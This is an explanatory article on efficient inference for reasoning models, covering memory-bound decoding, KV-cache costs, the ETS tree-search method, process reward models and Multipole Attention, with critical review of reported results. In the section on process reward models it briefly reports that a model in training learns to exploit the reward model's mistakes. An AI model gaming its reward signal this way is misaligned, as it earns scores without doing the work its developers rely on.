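# Amir Gholami's work on efficient inference-time search and reasoning models

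## Why does reasoning cost more in memory traffic than in arithmetic?

Amir Gholami is a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) who works on making neural networks more efficient to train and run. He earned his doctorate at UT Austin and belonged to the Nvidia team that first made training in 16-bit arithmetic possible, according to the UXL Foundation's *Amir Gholami AI HPC 2022* (2022). His regular co-authors include Coleman Hooper, Kurt Keutzer and Michael Mahoney. In 2025 the group published three methods for language models that do a lot of work on each answer: ETS, which trims a tree of candidate solutions; Multipole Attention, which speeds up long chains of thought; and Arbitrage, which divides the work between a small and a large model. Other researchers are the first authors of all three. The methods are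 based on the premise that the main bottleneck in reasoning is moving data out of memory. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the group, describes a method that adds arithmetic so that the chip has less data to read.

### Two ways to spend computation on an answer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and on hard mathematics and programming problems, generating more tokens tends to produce more correct answers. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to use them. One is search, in which the model generates many candidate solutions to a problem and the system takes a majority vote or keeps the candidate with the best score. The other is a single long chain of thought, in which the model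 works through the problem, tries alternatives and rechecks its work before giving a final answer. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to reason this way.

Reasoning chains are long. In their 2026 MLSys paper, *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues counted tokens on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The questions averaged 138 tokens. Answers from the reasoning model Qwen3-14B averaged 13,185 tokens, compared with 1,732 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model without reasoning training.

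A search that looks only at final answers spends much of its compute on solutions that went wrong early. A process reward model (PRM) helps avoid this by scoring each step of a partial solution, roughly estimating how promising the solution still looks at that point. Suppose a search holds four trajectories, or lines of reasoning, complete or not. The language model generates a few possible next steps for each. The PRM, which is a separate model, scores them, and the system drops the weak ones and branches again from the strong ones. Because the scores are estimates, the search can keep a bad step or drop a good one, and running the PRM takes additional compute. PRM scores matter in both ETS and Arbitrage.

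### One decoding step

Search and long chains of thought both require many tokens, and the model generates each sequence one token at a time because every token depends on all the earlier ones. This process is called decoding. At each step, the graphics processor (GPU) passes a vector of numbers representing the latest token through the model's layers. In each layer, it fetches the weights, which are numbers set during training, from the memory beside the processor and multiplies the vector by them. Three of the results are shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The key and value go into the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of all tokens so far. The attention operation then compares the query with every key in the cache and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of the values. After the last layer, the software turns the output into probabilities,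 picks a token, and starts over.

The processor reads the weights and the whole cache from memory again for every token, because its on-chip memory is too small to hold them.

How much memory traffic slows decoding depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations performed per byte read from memory. In a decoding step for one user, each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 295 operations per byte. Decoding for a single user therefore uses well under one percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. It is memory-bound, meaning that its speed depends on how fast the chip can read data, so doubling the chip's arithmetic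 capacity would not make it faster.

Prefill, the processing of the prompt before decoding begins, needs less memory traffic per operation. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every prompt token in parallel. Arithmetic intensity therefore rises with prompt length, and by Singh's formula about 300 tokens are enough to keep an H100 busy. For Qwen3, decoding reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025). Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, exploits this difference. Prefill's efficiency helps little when a 138-token question gets a 13,000-token answer, because almost all the tokens are produced by decoding.

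### What a larger batch can and cannot share

Companies that serve language models typically reduce memory traffic per token by decoding for many users at once. Every user needs the same weights, so one read serves the whole batch, and the amount of arithmetic per byte of weights read grows in proportion to the number of users. At around 295 users, this work would fully occupy an H100's arithmetic units.

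The caches do not work this way, because each user has a different conversation and hence a different cache. Doubling the users doubles both the bytes and the operations, so the ratio stays the same. Trajectories that branch from the same beginning are an exception, because they can share the cache for that part. Many models reduce the problem by letting several queries use the same stored key and value, but this raises the intensity only by a small fixed factor, four for Qwen3-8B. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) concludes that attention during generation remains memory-bound at any batch size.

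Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is convenient for working this out in numbers. Qwen's configuration file lists 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation's stored vectors) of dimension 128. With one key and one value per head, and two bytes per number, every token adds

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

to the cache, or about 147 KB. The model card from Qwen gives 8.2 billion parameters, which makes 16.4 GB of weights at 16 bits, and a native limit of 32,768 tokens. A sequence of that length has a cache of 4.8 GB. Eight of them come to 38.7 GB, which fits beside the weights in the 80 GB that NVIDIA lists for the H100. Dividing bytes by bandwidth and operations by peak speed gives the time for one decoding step:

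| | One sequence | Eight sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 4.9 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Reading the caches | 1.4 ms | 11.5 ms |
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 0.04 ms | 0.3 ms |

Reading the weights takes no longer for eight users than for one, so each user's share of that time falls from 4.9 ms to 0.6 ms. Each user's cache still takes 1.4 ms to read. Real software reaches neither the full bandwidth nor the full arithmetic speed, but with more than 16 ms of reading against 0.3 ms of arithmetic, these estimates could be well off and reading would still take longer. The operator can't enlarge the batch until the arithmetic catches up, because the memory left after the weights holds only 13 caches of this length, far fewer than 295.

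### Why long answers cost more than their length

The table shows a single step near the end of a long answer. Each new token requires reading all the cached tokens before it, so over a whole answer of n tokens, the model reads roughly n²/2 cached tokens, leaving the prompt aside. For Qwen3-8B, an answer of 16,384 tokens means reading about 20 TB of cache. Doubling the length raises this to 79 TB, which takes an H100 about 24 seconds at full bandwidth for one user, while reads of the weights only double. The arithmetic in attention also grows with the square of the length, but at four operations per byte it takes far less time than the reads. Sparse attention is appealing because it reads only the cached tokens that seem important for the current one.

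Estimates that count only operations miss this memory traffic, and Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that they have led people to choose the wrong model. Earlier work on test-time compute counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), and by that measure the most efficient way to a high score was often to sample a small model many times. Sadhukhan and colleagues also counted memory access when they compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME problems. By their measure, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts did better, because a model's cache does not shrink in proportion to its size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, about three times the size of the model, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB. The accuracies come from running the models, but the efficiency estimates come from a formula based on the specifications of Nvidia's B200. The formula assumes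 batches large enough to make reading the weights negligible, so the effect would be weaker for a service with few users.

Zhao and colleagues report that when an H100 serves Qwen3-8B with a batch of 128 and outputs of 8,192 tokens, loading the cache takes 21 ms per step on average and accounts for over 70% of latency. That time is about right, since 128 caches, each half full on average, hold 77 GB, which an H100 would need 23 ms to read. But 77 GB of cache and 16.4 GB of weights do not fit on one 80 GB card, so the figure is probably a calculation, or else the setup had more memory than a single card. Their other result, from profiling Qwen3-8B on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used serving program, is firmer. On AIME problems with answers averaging 12,000 tokens, attention took more than 77% of the running time, and the arithmetic units stayed below 50% utilization even in the parts of the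 model that do the most arithmetic.

### The memory wall

The argument dates from 1995, when the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee pointed out that processor speed was growing much faster than memory speed, so memory would eventually limit how fast programs ran, however fast the processor. They called this the memory wall. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) revisited the argument in *AI and Memory Wall*, using data on the hardware and models developed since. They found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3.0 times every two years, or about 60,000-fold in total, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6 times every two years, or about 100-fold. Bandwidth between chips grew only 1.4 times every two years, so spreading a model over several chips does not easily avoid the problem.

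To show this effect in language models, Gholami and colleagues timed GPT-2, which generates text token by token, against BERT, which processes a whole text in parallel. GPT-2 and BERT-Base have nearly the same configuration and need about the same number of operations for a text of a given length. GPT-2 was much slower at every length because it had to read its weights again for each token. The experiment was modest, using small models on an Intel server CPU, and its batch size of one shows the effect most strongly. They say in a footnote that the conclusion may not hold for large batches or for summarizing long documents, where much of the work is prompt processing. The summarization exception doesn't apply to long reasoning, because its prompts are short. Large batches reduce memory traffic per token for the weights but, for the reasons above, not for the caches.

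It is less clear whether the gap is still widening. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the divergence to continue. Recent chips do not support this expectation for the 16-bit arithmetic in the example above. The table combines specifications that Patel and Singh collected with NVIDIA's own for its Blackwell Ultra (2025) and Rubin (2026) generations. Speeds are for dense arithmetic, without the shortcuts for zeros that often double the advertised figure.

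| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Bytes read per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 156 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 trillion | 3.35 trillion | 295 |
| H200 (2024) | 990 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 206 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 trillion | 7.37 trillion | 313 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2,500 trillion | 8 trillion | 313 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 trillion | 19.2 trillion | 208 |

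At 16-bit precision, the ratio of arithmetic throughput to memory bandwidth nearly doubled between the A100 and the H100 and has since moved up and down without a trend. The H200 is an H100 with faster memory and no extra arithmetic, a change aimed at decoding. In 8-bit arithmetic the ratio is still rising, from about 590 operations per byte on the H100 to about 910 on Rubin. Even with the lower 16-bit ratio, the eight-sequence step from the Qwen3-8B example would take a Rubin GPU about 2.9 ms of reading and 0.07 ms of arithmetic, a ratio of about forty to one.

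## How does ETS make tree search cheaper without losing accuracy?

Trajectories that begin the same way can share the cache for that beginning (KV sharing), so the memory a tree search needs depends partly on which branches it keeps. Hooper, Kim and colleagues use this to decide which branches to prune in *ETS: Efficient Tree Search for Inference-Time Scaling* (February 2025, revised June 2025). Their method drops trajectories that take up extra cache while repeating the content of others, and keeps those that take a different approach.

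### Beam search, DVTS and REBASE

ETS builds on earlier search methods that differ in how they use PRM scores. The width of a search is the number of continuations it samples at each step. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring trajectories. At width 256, it might keep 16 and sample 16 continuations of each. The trajectories it keeps are often similar, which limits how much a wider search helps. Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS) splits the tree into separate subtrees and runs beam search inside each, so that one group of similar, high-scoring trajectories cannot replace all the others.

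REBASE has no fixed cutoff. It divides the next round of continuations among the current trajectories according to their scores. Going from the highest score to the lowest, it gives trajectory i

W_i = N_i × exp(R_i / T) / Σ exp(R_k / T), rounded up,

where R_i is the PRM score, N_i is the number of continuations still to hand out, and the sum covers the trajectories that have not yet had their turn. The temperature T controls how strongly the search favors the leaders, and Hooper and colleagues set it to 0.2. If three trajectories score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.72 and there are 16 continuations to hand out, they get 8, 5 and 3. Weaker trajectories therefore survive longer than in beam search. This makes REBASE more accurate at the same width, but it also keeps more separate branches in memory.

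### Why model calls and FLOPs mislead

Earlier work compared search methods by counting model calls or FLOPs. To check these measures, Hooper and colleagues ran all three methods at width 256 on 100 of the 500 high-school competition problems in MATH500. Llemma-34B, an open mathematics model, generated the steps on one H100, and a PRM of the same size scored them on another. The methods needed similar numbers of model calls and similar FLOPs, which the team estimated from the number of tokens generated. But REBASE took much longer than the other two and had a much larger cache.

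Sharing cache between trajectories can save a lot of memory. Qwen3-8B uses 147 KB of cache per token, so a hypothetical search with 256 trajectories of 500 tokens each would need 18.9 GB without sharing. If the trajectories fell into 16 families, with the first 400 tokens shared within each family, the search would need 4.7 GB.

A larger cache costs time in three ways:

- The GPU has more data to read for each new token.
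- If the caches do not all fit in memory, the serving software splits the trajectories into successive batches and reads the model's weights again for each one.
- If the software evicts the cache of earlier steps to make room, it has to recompute that cache when the search needs it again.

Avoiding the extra reads requires attention software that reads a shared beginning once for all the trajectories that use it. SGLang, the serving program in these experiments, stored each shared beginning only once but did not yet have such software, so ETS's speedup must have come mainly from the other two effects.

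Hooper and colleagues recommend total cache size, summed over all search steps, as a better measure of efficiency for methods of equal width. Their profiling supports this for one model at one width.

### What ETS maximizes

The tree consists of nodes, each holding one reasoning step, and the latest step of each trajectory is a leaf. At every step of the search, ETS chooses the set of leaves with the highest value of

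(share of REBASE weight kept) − λ_b × (share of nodes kept) + λ_d × (share of meaning clusters covered).

The first term favors promising trajectories, weighting them by the W_i from the REBASE formula. The second penalizes memory use by counting the nodes that the chosen leaves depend on, with each shared node counted once. The third rewards variety by counting the groups of similar steps that still have at least one member. The constants λ_b and λ_d weight the memory penalty and the variety reward, respectively. Hooper and colleagues kept λ_d at 1 and tried values of λ_b from 1 to 2.

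ETS has to choose which trajectories to keep across the whole tree at once, because the memory freed by dropping one depends on which others are dropped. If two trajectories share their first ten steps and differ in the eleventh, dropping one frees a single node, while dropping both frees all twelve. Checking every combination is impossible, since 256 leaves have 2^256 subsets. Hooper and colleagues wrote the choice as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and every formula is a weighted sum. Each leaf, inner node and cluster gets a variable that is 1 if it is kept and 0 otherwise. The constraints require the search to keep at least one leaf, and to keep every inner node above a leaf it keeps. An off-the-shelf solver then finds the best combination.

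ETS forms the clusters by using a small BERT-type language model, fine-tuned on mathematical sentences, to turn the last step of each trajectory into a vector. Steps with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The clustering algorithm starts with every vector in its own group and merges the closest groups until the distance between them passes a fixed threshold, so the number of clusters can change from step to step. In one example from the paper, two trajectories are redundant because one begins by stating that average speed is total distance divided by total time, and the other begins by proposing to divide the distance by the time. The team considered penalizing similarity between pairs of trajectories directly, but that would have made the problem quadratic and too slow to solve for wide searches. One weakness is that the clustering uses only the last step, so two trajectories that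 reach similar sentences by different routes count as duplicates.

### A worked example

Take a small tree and leave out the root, which every trajectory shares. Node A has two leaves, a1 with weight 8 and a2 with weight 3, which express the same idea. Node B has one leaf, b1, with weight 5, which takes a different approach. The tree has five nodes, a total weight of 16 and two clusters. With λ_b = 1.5 and λ_d = 1, the main options score as follows:

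| Leaves kept | Weight kept | Nodes kept | Score without coverage | Clusters covered | Score with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8/16 | 2/5 | −0.10 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| b1 | 5/16 | 2/5 | −0.2875 | 1/2 | 0.2125 |
| a1, a2 | 11/16 | 3/5 | −0.2125 | 1/2 | 0.2875 |
| a1, b1 | 13/16 | 4/5 | −0.3875 | 2/2 | **0.6125** |
| a1, a2, b1 | 16/16 | 5/5 | −0.50 | 2/2 | 0.50 |

Without the coverage term, ETS would keep only a1, and the search would lose its only alternative approach. With the term, ETS keeps both a1 and b1 and prunes only the redundant leaf. It then applies the REBASE formula again to the remaining leaves. If the weights came from the scores in the earlier example, a1 gets 10 of the 16 continuations and b1 gets 6. The search is as wide as before but continues from a smaller tree.

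The coverage scores in the table use the definition Hooper and colleagues give in words, which counts a cluster as covered if the search keeps any of its leaves. The matching constraint is z_k ≤ Σ x_i, where z_k is the variable for cluster k and the x_i are the variables for its leaves. The constraint in the appendix is instead z_k ≤ x_i for every leaf i in the cluster, which would count a cluster only if the search kept all its leaves. In the example, keeping a1 and b1 would then score only 0.1125, and keeping everything would score highest, at 0.50. The printed constraint is probably a misprint, because it rewards the redundancy that ETS is meant to remove.

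### Results

Hooper and colleagues tested three generator-PRM pairs on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They selected each final answer by a vote weighted by PRM scores. Each cell below lists REBASE's accuracy, ETS's accuracy, and how many times smaller the ETS cache was.

| Model and benchmark | Width 16 | Width 64 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-34B, MATH500 | 47.2 / 47.0 / 1.2× | 50.8 / 51.2 / 1.5× | 52.0 / 52.8 / 1.8× |
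| Mistral-7B, MATH500 | 38.8 / 39.4 / 1.3× | 43.4 / 43.2 / 1.3× | 42.4 / 42.2 / 1.7× |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 48.0 / 48.0 / 1.2× | 52.6 / 52.4 / 1.5× | 53.8 / 53.8 / 1.6× |
| Llemma-34B, GSM8K | 87.7 / 87.5 / 1.5× | 89.0 / 89.3 / 1.7× | 89.3 / 89.3 / 1.8× |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 88.6 / 88.3 / 1.2× | 89.1 / 89.2 / 1.6× | 90.1 / 89.6 / 1.3× |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 82.3 / 82.7 / 1.1× | 85.9 / 85.8 / 1.2× | 88.1 / 88.3 / 1.3× |

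ETS scores higher than REBASE in seven of the 18 comparisons, lower in eight and the same in three. None of the differences is large. On MATH500, the 0.8-point gain for Llemma-34B at width 256 amounts to four problems, which could easily be due to chance. ETS reduces the cache by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and the 1.8 in the paper's abstract is the best result in the table.

The team measured throughput on H100s, running Llemma-34B at width 256 on 100 MATH500 problems. They tried four settings for the number of questions run in parallel and used the best one for each method. ETS had 1.4 times the throughput of REBASE. Embedding, clustering and solving the integer program took about 2% of the running time.

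The scores in the table are dated and useful only for comparing one search method with another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports 97.3% on MATH500 with a single attempt per problem, and 83.9% for a version with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### How well the accuracy claim holds up

The finding that ETS loses almost no accuracy is less impressive because it partly results from how the team chose λ_b. For each result, they used the largest value that lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. They mention no separate set of problems for making this choice, so they apparently made it on the benchmarks they report.

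Mistral-7B on GSM8K also breaks the 0.2-point rule, losing 0.3 points at width 16 and 0.5 at width 256. The code repository, SqueezeAILab's *ETS* (2025), describes settings files for each width on MATH500 and mentions none for GSM8K. If the team tuned λ_b on MATH500 and reused it on GSM8K, that would explain why both exceptions are on GSM8K. It would also make the GSM8K results a fairer test, and the losses there are still small.

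The June revision reports no results for ETS without the coverage term, so we don't know how much the clustering contributes to accuracy. The paper reports throughput for only one model at one search width. The PRM that guided Llama-3.2-1B had about eight times as many parameters as that model, so shrinking the generator's cache might speed up the whole search much less in that case.

ETS did less well in an outside test. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran REBASE and ETS as baselines at widths 8 and 16 in *Breaking the Reward Barrier*, which presents SPEX, a system for speeding up tree searches. ETS was less accurate than REBASE in 21 of 24 comparisons, and with the two Llemma models it scored 1.9 points lower on average. For Llemma-34B on MATH500 at width 16, Zhong and colleagues report 45.6 for ETS and 48.0 for REBASE, while Hooper and colleagues report 47.0 and 47.2.

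The tests are small, and each question on the harder benchmarks is worth 3.3 points, but 21 out of 24 is too lopsided to be chance. A likely reason is that narrow searches contain few duplicates, so pruning is more likely to remove something useful. The value of λ_b, which Zhong and colleagues do not report, may also have been too high for these widths. Nobody has published an independent test at width 256, where the savings are largest.

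### Process reward models and reasoning models

ETS's developers list two limitations. They tested it only on mathematics, and it needs a trained PRM. DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. A model in training also learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, and retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates the training process.

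DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which follows one path at a time and uses the outcome to decide where to look next. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so the team capped the number of branches per node, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train the model that scored partial solutions well enough to keep improving the results.

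Much of this concerns training, while ETS uses its PRM only when answering questions. DeepSeek itself writes that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and that tree search can improve on what a reasoning model achieves alone. But the first two difficulties also apply to ETS, which needs well-defined steps and a reliable score for each.

Later work has used substitutes for the PRM. Zhong and colleagues tested two reasoning models, scoring steps by the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. With REBASE at width 8, both models' accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 80.0%, from 53.3% with a single chain of thought. But a plain majority vote also helps reasoning models, and it raised R1's accuracy on the same competition from 79.8% to 86.7%. Because the experiment compared tree search only with a single chain, it does not show whether the tree was worth its extra complexity.

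### SPEX, FETCH and Gambit

SPEX reduces a delay that remains in ETS. At each step, REBASE and ETS wait until every trajectory has finished and been scored before allocating the next continuations. Some steps are much longer than others, so part of the GPU's capacity sits idle while the slowest ones finish. SPEX uses that capacity to start extending the finished trajectories, predicting the allocation from the scores already available, and cancels branches that turn out to be unneeded. It also ends a search early once one answer has a clear lead. Across REBASE and ETS, this raised throughput by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. The gain shrinks as more questions are processed at once, because the GPU has less idle capacity.

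FETCH appeared in the same month as ETS and starts from the same observation about duplicates. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) merge equivalent steps into a single node instead of pruning them, and average the scores from several scoring models to make the scores steadier. In best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring node, FETCH cut the tokens per GSM8K problem from 2,470 to 870 and raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.2%. It did little to reduce token use in beam search, which expands a fixed number of nodes regardless, and slightly increased it on competition problems.

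FETCH also gives a reason to be careful about the clustering in ETS. Wang and colleagues found that a general-purpose embedding model often missed differences in numbers, which can decide whether two mathematical steps are equivalent. On GSM8K steps, its similarity scores correlated at 0.46 with human judgments. Training the model to recognize equivalent steps raised the correlation to 0.88. ETS uses an embedding model trained on mathematical text, but Hooper and colleagues do not report how well the resulting clusters match human judgments.

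*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents Gambit, a search method for reasoning models. Gambit treats each blank line in the chain of thought as the end of a step. A small network scores each step from the model's internal activations, so Gambit needs no separate PRM. The method keeps a fixed pool of trajectories, 256 in the tests, and at regular intervals replaces the 16 lowest-scoring trajectories with 16 new branches from the best ones. The new branches share their parents' cache. A trajectory must generate 12,000 tokens before it can branch, because early scores are unreliable.

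Yang and colleagues tested three reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. In the best case, Gambit used 1.75 million tokens per problem, compared with 5.56 million for a majority vote over 256 independent answers, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.8%. They also compared Gambit with STEP, a method that uses the same scorer but does not replace the trajectories it removes. Gambit was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons and equal in the other three. It often generated fewer tokens than STEP but was no faster because more of its trajectories ran to full length, which shows that token counts, like FLOPs, can be a poor guide to running time.

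The Gambit tests did not include ETS or REBASE, and Wang and colleagues did not compare FETCH with ETS. The published figures for FETCH and ETS are not comparable, because the FETCH results count only tokens, while the main ETS results count cache size. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for a standard way of reporting compute so that such methods can be compared.

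## How does Multipole Attention speed up long chains of thought?

ETS saves memory by dropping branches of a search, but a single chain of thought has no branches. Sparse attention can instead skip the cached tokens that seem unimportant at each step. *Multipole Attention for Efficient Long Context Reasoning* (Hooper, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) aims to fix two weaknesses of sparse attention in reasoning models. First, the skipped tokens contribute nothing to the result, although a long derivation may depend a little on many of them. Second, many sparse methods index the prompt in advance to find important tokens quickly, but they cannot index tokens that the model has not written yet.

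### QUEST and Squeezed Attention

A sparse method has to estimate which tokens matter without reading them all. QUEST (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the cache into pages of consecutive tokens, typically 16 per page, and stores the smallest and largest value that each page's keys take in each coordinate. For each query, QUEST multiplies each query coordinate by whichever of the two stored values gives the larger product, then adds up the products. This sum is an upper bound on the score of any key in the page. With the query (2, −1) and a page holding the keys (1, 1) and (3, 3), the bound is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, although the keys score only 1 and 3. QUEST then reads the pages with the highest bounds. It keeps the other pages in the cache, because a token that is irrelevant now may matter later.

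Neighboring tokens often have little in common, so a page may mix important and unimportant keys. *Squeezed Attention* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the Berkeley group, instead groups keys by similarity. Its method is designed for long prompts that many requests share, such as software documentation. Before any request arrives, k-means sorts the prompt's keys into clusters by repeatedly assigning each key to the nearest centroid and recomputing the centroids. The model then compares each query with the centroids and reads only the keys in the best-matching clusters. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, this reduced the number of keys to read by a factor of 3.1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 8 with a loss of half a point. But because the clustering happens in advance, it covers only the prompt.

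### Approximating what attention skips

Multipole Attention uses each centroid twice, to find important keys and to stand in for unimportant ones. In full attention, the output for a query q is the sum of exp(q·k) v over all cached tokens, divided by the sum of exp(q·k), where k and v are a token's key and value. Multipole Attention approximates both sums in four steps:

1. It compares q with the centroid of every cluster and gives cluster i the score exp(q·K_ci) / Σ N_j exp(q·K_cj), where K_ci is the centroid of the cluster's keys and N_j is the number of keys in cluster j.
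2. It takes clusters from the highest score down until they contain a fixed number of tokens, called the token budget. For these tokens it reads the keys and values and computes the exact terms.
3. For each remaining cluster, it adds N_i exp(q·K_ci) V_ci to the upper sum and N_i exp(q·K_ci) to the lower one, where V_ci is the average of the cluster's values.
4. It divides the upper sum by the lower one.

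Step 3 is the main addition to Squeezed Attention. It treats a cluster of 16 tokens as 16 copies of one average token. This takes little extra work because step 1 has already compared the query with the key centroids, so only the value centroids remain to be read. The centroids take up one sixteenth as much space as the cache, so the method always reads at least 6% of what full attention reads. For a context of 16,000 tokens and a budget of 512, Hooper and colleagues put the total at 11%.

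Multipole Attention is named after the fast multipole method in physics. To compute the gravitational pull on a star, that method treats a distant group of stars as a single mass and calculates the pull of each nearby star separately. In Multipole Attention, a key is distant if it matches the query poorly, regardless of its position in the text. The physics method can also add correction terms for the shape of each group, but Multipole Attention uses only the first term, the monopole, which ignores shape.

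A two-level version of Multipole Attention uses one coarse centroid per 64 tokens and one fine centroid per 8. It first compares the query with the coarse centroids, and those with low scores stand in for their whole clusters. In the remaining clusters, it compares the query with the fine centroids and computes exact attention only for the tokens under the highest-scoring ones. At 16,000 tokens and a budget of 128, this reduces the share of the cache that is read from 9% to 5%.

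### How large the error is

Suppose a skipped cluster has two keys, which score 1 and 3 against the query. Exact attention would add e + e³ = 22.8 to the softmax denominator for these keys. Their centroid scores 2, so Multipole Attention adds 2e² = 14.8, which is 35% too low. If the keys instead score 1.9 and 2.1, the centroid still scores 2, and the estimate of 14.78 is close to the true contribution of 14.85.

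The estimate is never too high. The exponential function is convex, so the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. *DecoupAttn* (2026), which concerns video models, proves this and shows that the leading part of the shortfall is proportional to the variance of the scores within the cluster. That part is about half the variance times the estimate. In the first example the variance is 1, so increasing the estimate of 14.8 by half gives 22.2, close to the true 22.8.

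Even a poor estimate of a cluster's weight can be better than none. If the keys scored exactly contribute 100 to the denominator, the cluster whose two keys score 1 and 3 should receive 18.6% of the total weight. Multipole Attention gives it 12.9%, and ordinary sparse attention gives it nothing. Using the average value, V_ci, introduces a second error because it weights both values equally, when the key that scores 3 should account for 88% of the cluster's contribution.

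The worst case is a cluster with one important key among many irrelevant ones. If 15 keys score 0 and one scores 8, the centroid scores only 0.5, and the cluster's estimated contribution to the sum is 26 instead of 2,996. The low centroid score also makes the method likely to use this estimate rather than compute exact attention for the cluster. QUEST's bound, by contrast, cannot miss a high-scoring key, but QUEST may use part of its budget on pages that contain none.

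*Multipole Semantic Attention* (Mitchell and Kersting, 2025), which presents a related method for training models on long texts, gives a reason to take this error seriously. When Mitchell and Kersting tried plain key centroids in pretrained Llama models, prediction error shot up immediately. The approximation worked once they weighted each cluster's average toward the keys that typical queries favor. However, the failed version had 128 clusters for 64,000 tokens, or about 500 keys per cluster. Multipole Attention's clusters are some thirty times smaller and should be much tighter, so it may not fail in the same way.

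### Clustering tokens as the model writes them

Running k-means over the whole cache after every token would take more time than it saved. Hooper and colleagues therefore divide the text into blocks of about 8,000 tokens and cluster each block separately. Only the last block changes as the model writes. When it reaches 12,000 tokens, the first 8,000 become a finished block and the other 4,000 start the next one.

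The most recent 128 to 256 tokens stay outside the clusters, and the model always computes attention to them exactly. Every 128 steps, the oldest 128 of these tokens join the last block. The software picks some of them at random as new centroids, assigns the rest to the nearest centroid, and refines the block's clusters with three rounds of k-means.

Position encoding complicates the clustering. Most current models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so two keys with similar content can look different just because they are far apart. Hooper and colleagues adopted an earlier technique that computes the centroids as if every key were at the same distance from the query.

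### Accuracy

LongBench-V2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent on questions with fewer than 32,000 tokens of context, averaged over three runs.

| Token budget | Full attention | QUEST | Squeezed Attention | Multipole Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 41.5 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| 512 | 41.5 | 22.2 | 40.2 | 40.4 |

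In these tests, Squeezed Attention also used the new online clustering, so the difference between the last two columns mainly reflects the approximation of skipped keys. At the larger budget, the approximation adds a negligible 0.2 points. Squeezed Attention was already within 1.3 points of full attention, so there was little left to gain.

QUEST's scores are suspiciously low, since guessing on these four-option questions would get 25%. QUEST probably often left the model unable to finish with an answer. Hooper and colleagues report that even with full attention, Qwen3-8B fell below 25% on longer questions, mainly because it repeated itself endlessly. Independent tests of QUEST have had mixed results. In *MOIRA* (2026) it preserved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, but in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) it averaged 79.0 on long-context tasks at 32,000 tokens, against 89.7 for full attention.

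The approximation helped much more on GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic arithmetic problems with long prompts. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved, by context length and number of arithmetic operations.

| Method and budget | 8K, one operation | 8K, two operations | 16K, one operation | 16K, two operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
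| Squeezed, 128 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Multipole, 128 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Squeezed, 512 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Multipole, 512 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Multipole Attention beats Squeezed Attention in every column at both budgets, and the two-level versions show the same pattern. Differences of a few points are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for an approximation to score 0.82 when full attention scores 0.76. At the smallest budget and the longer context, the method's accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.40.

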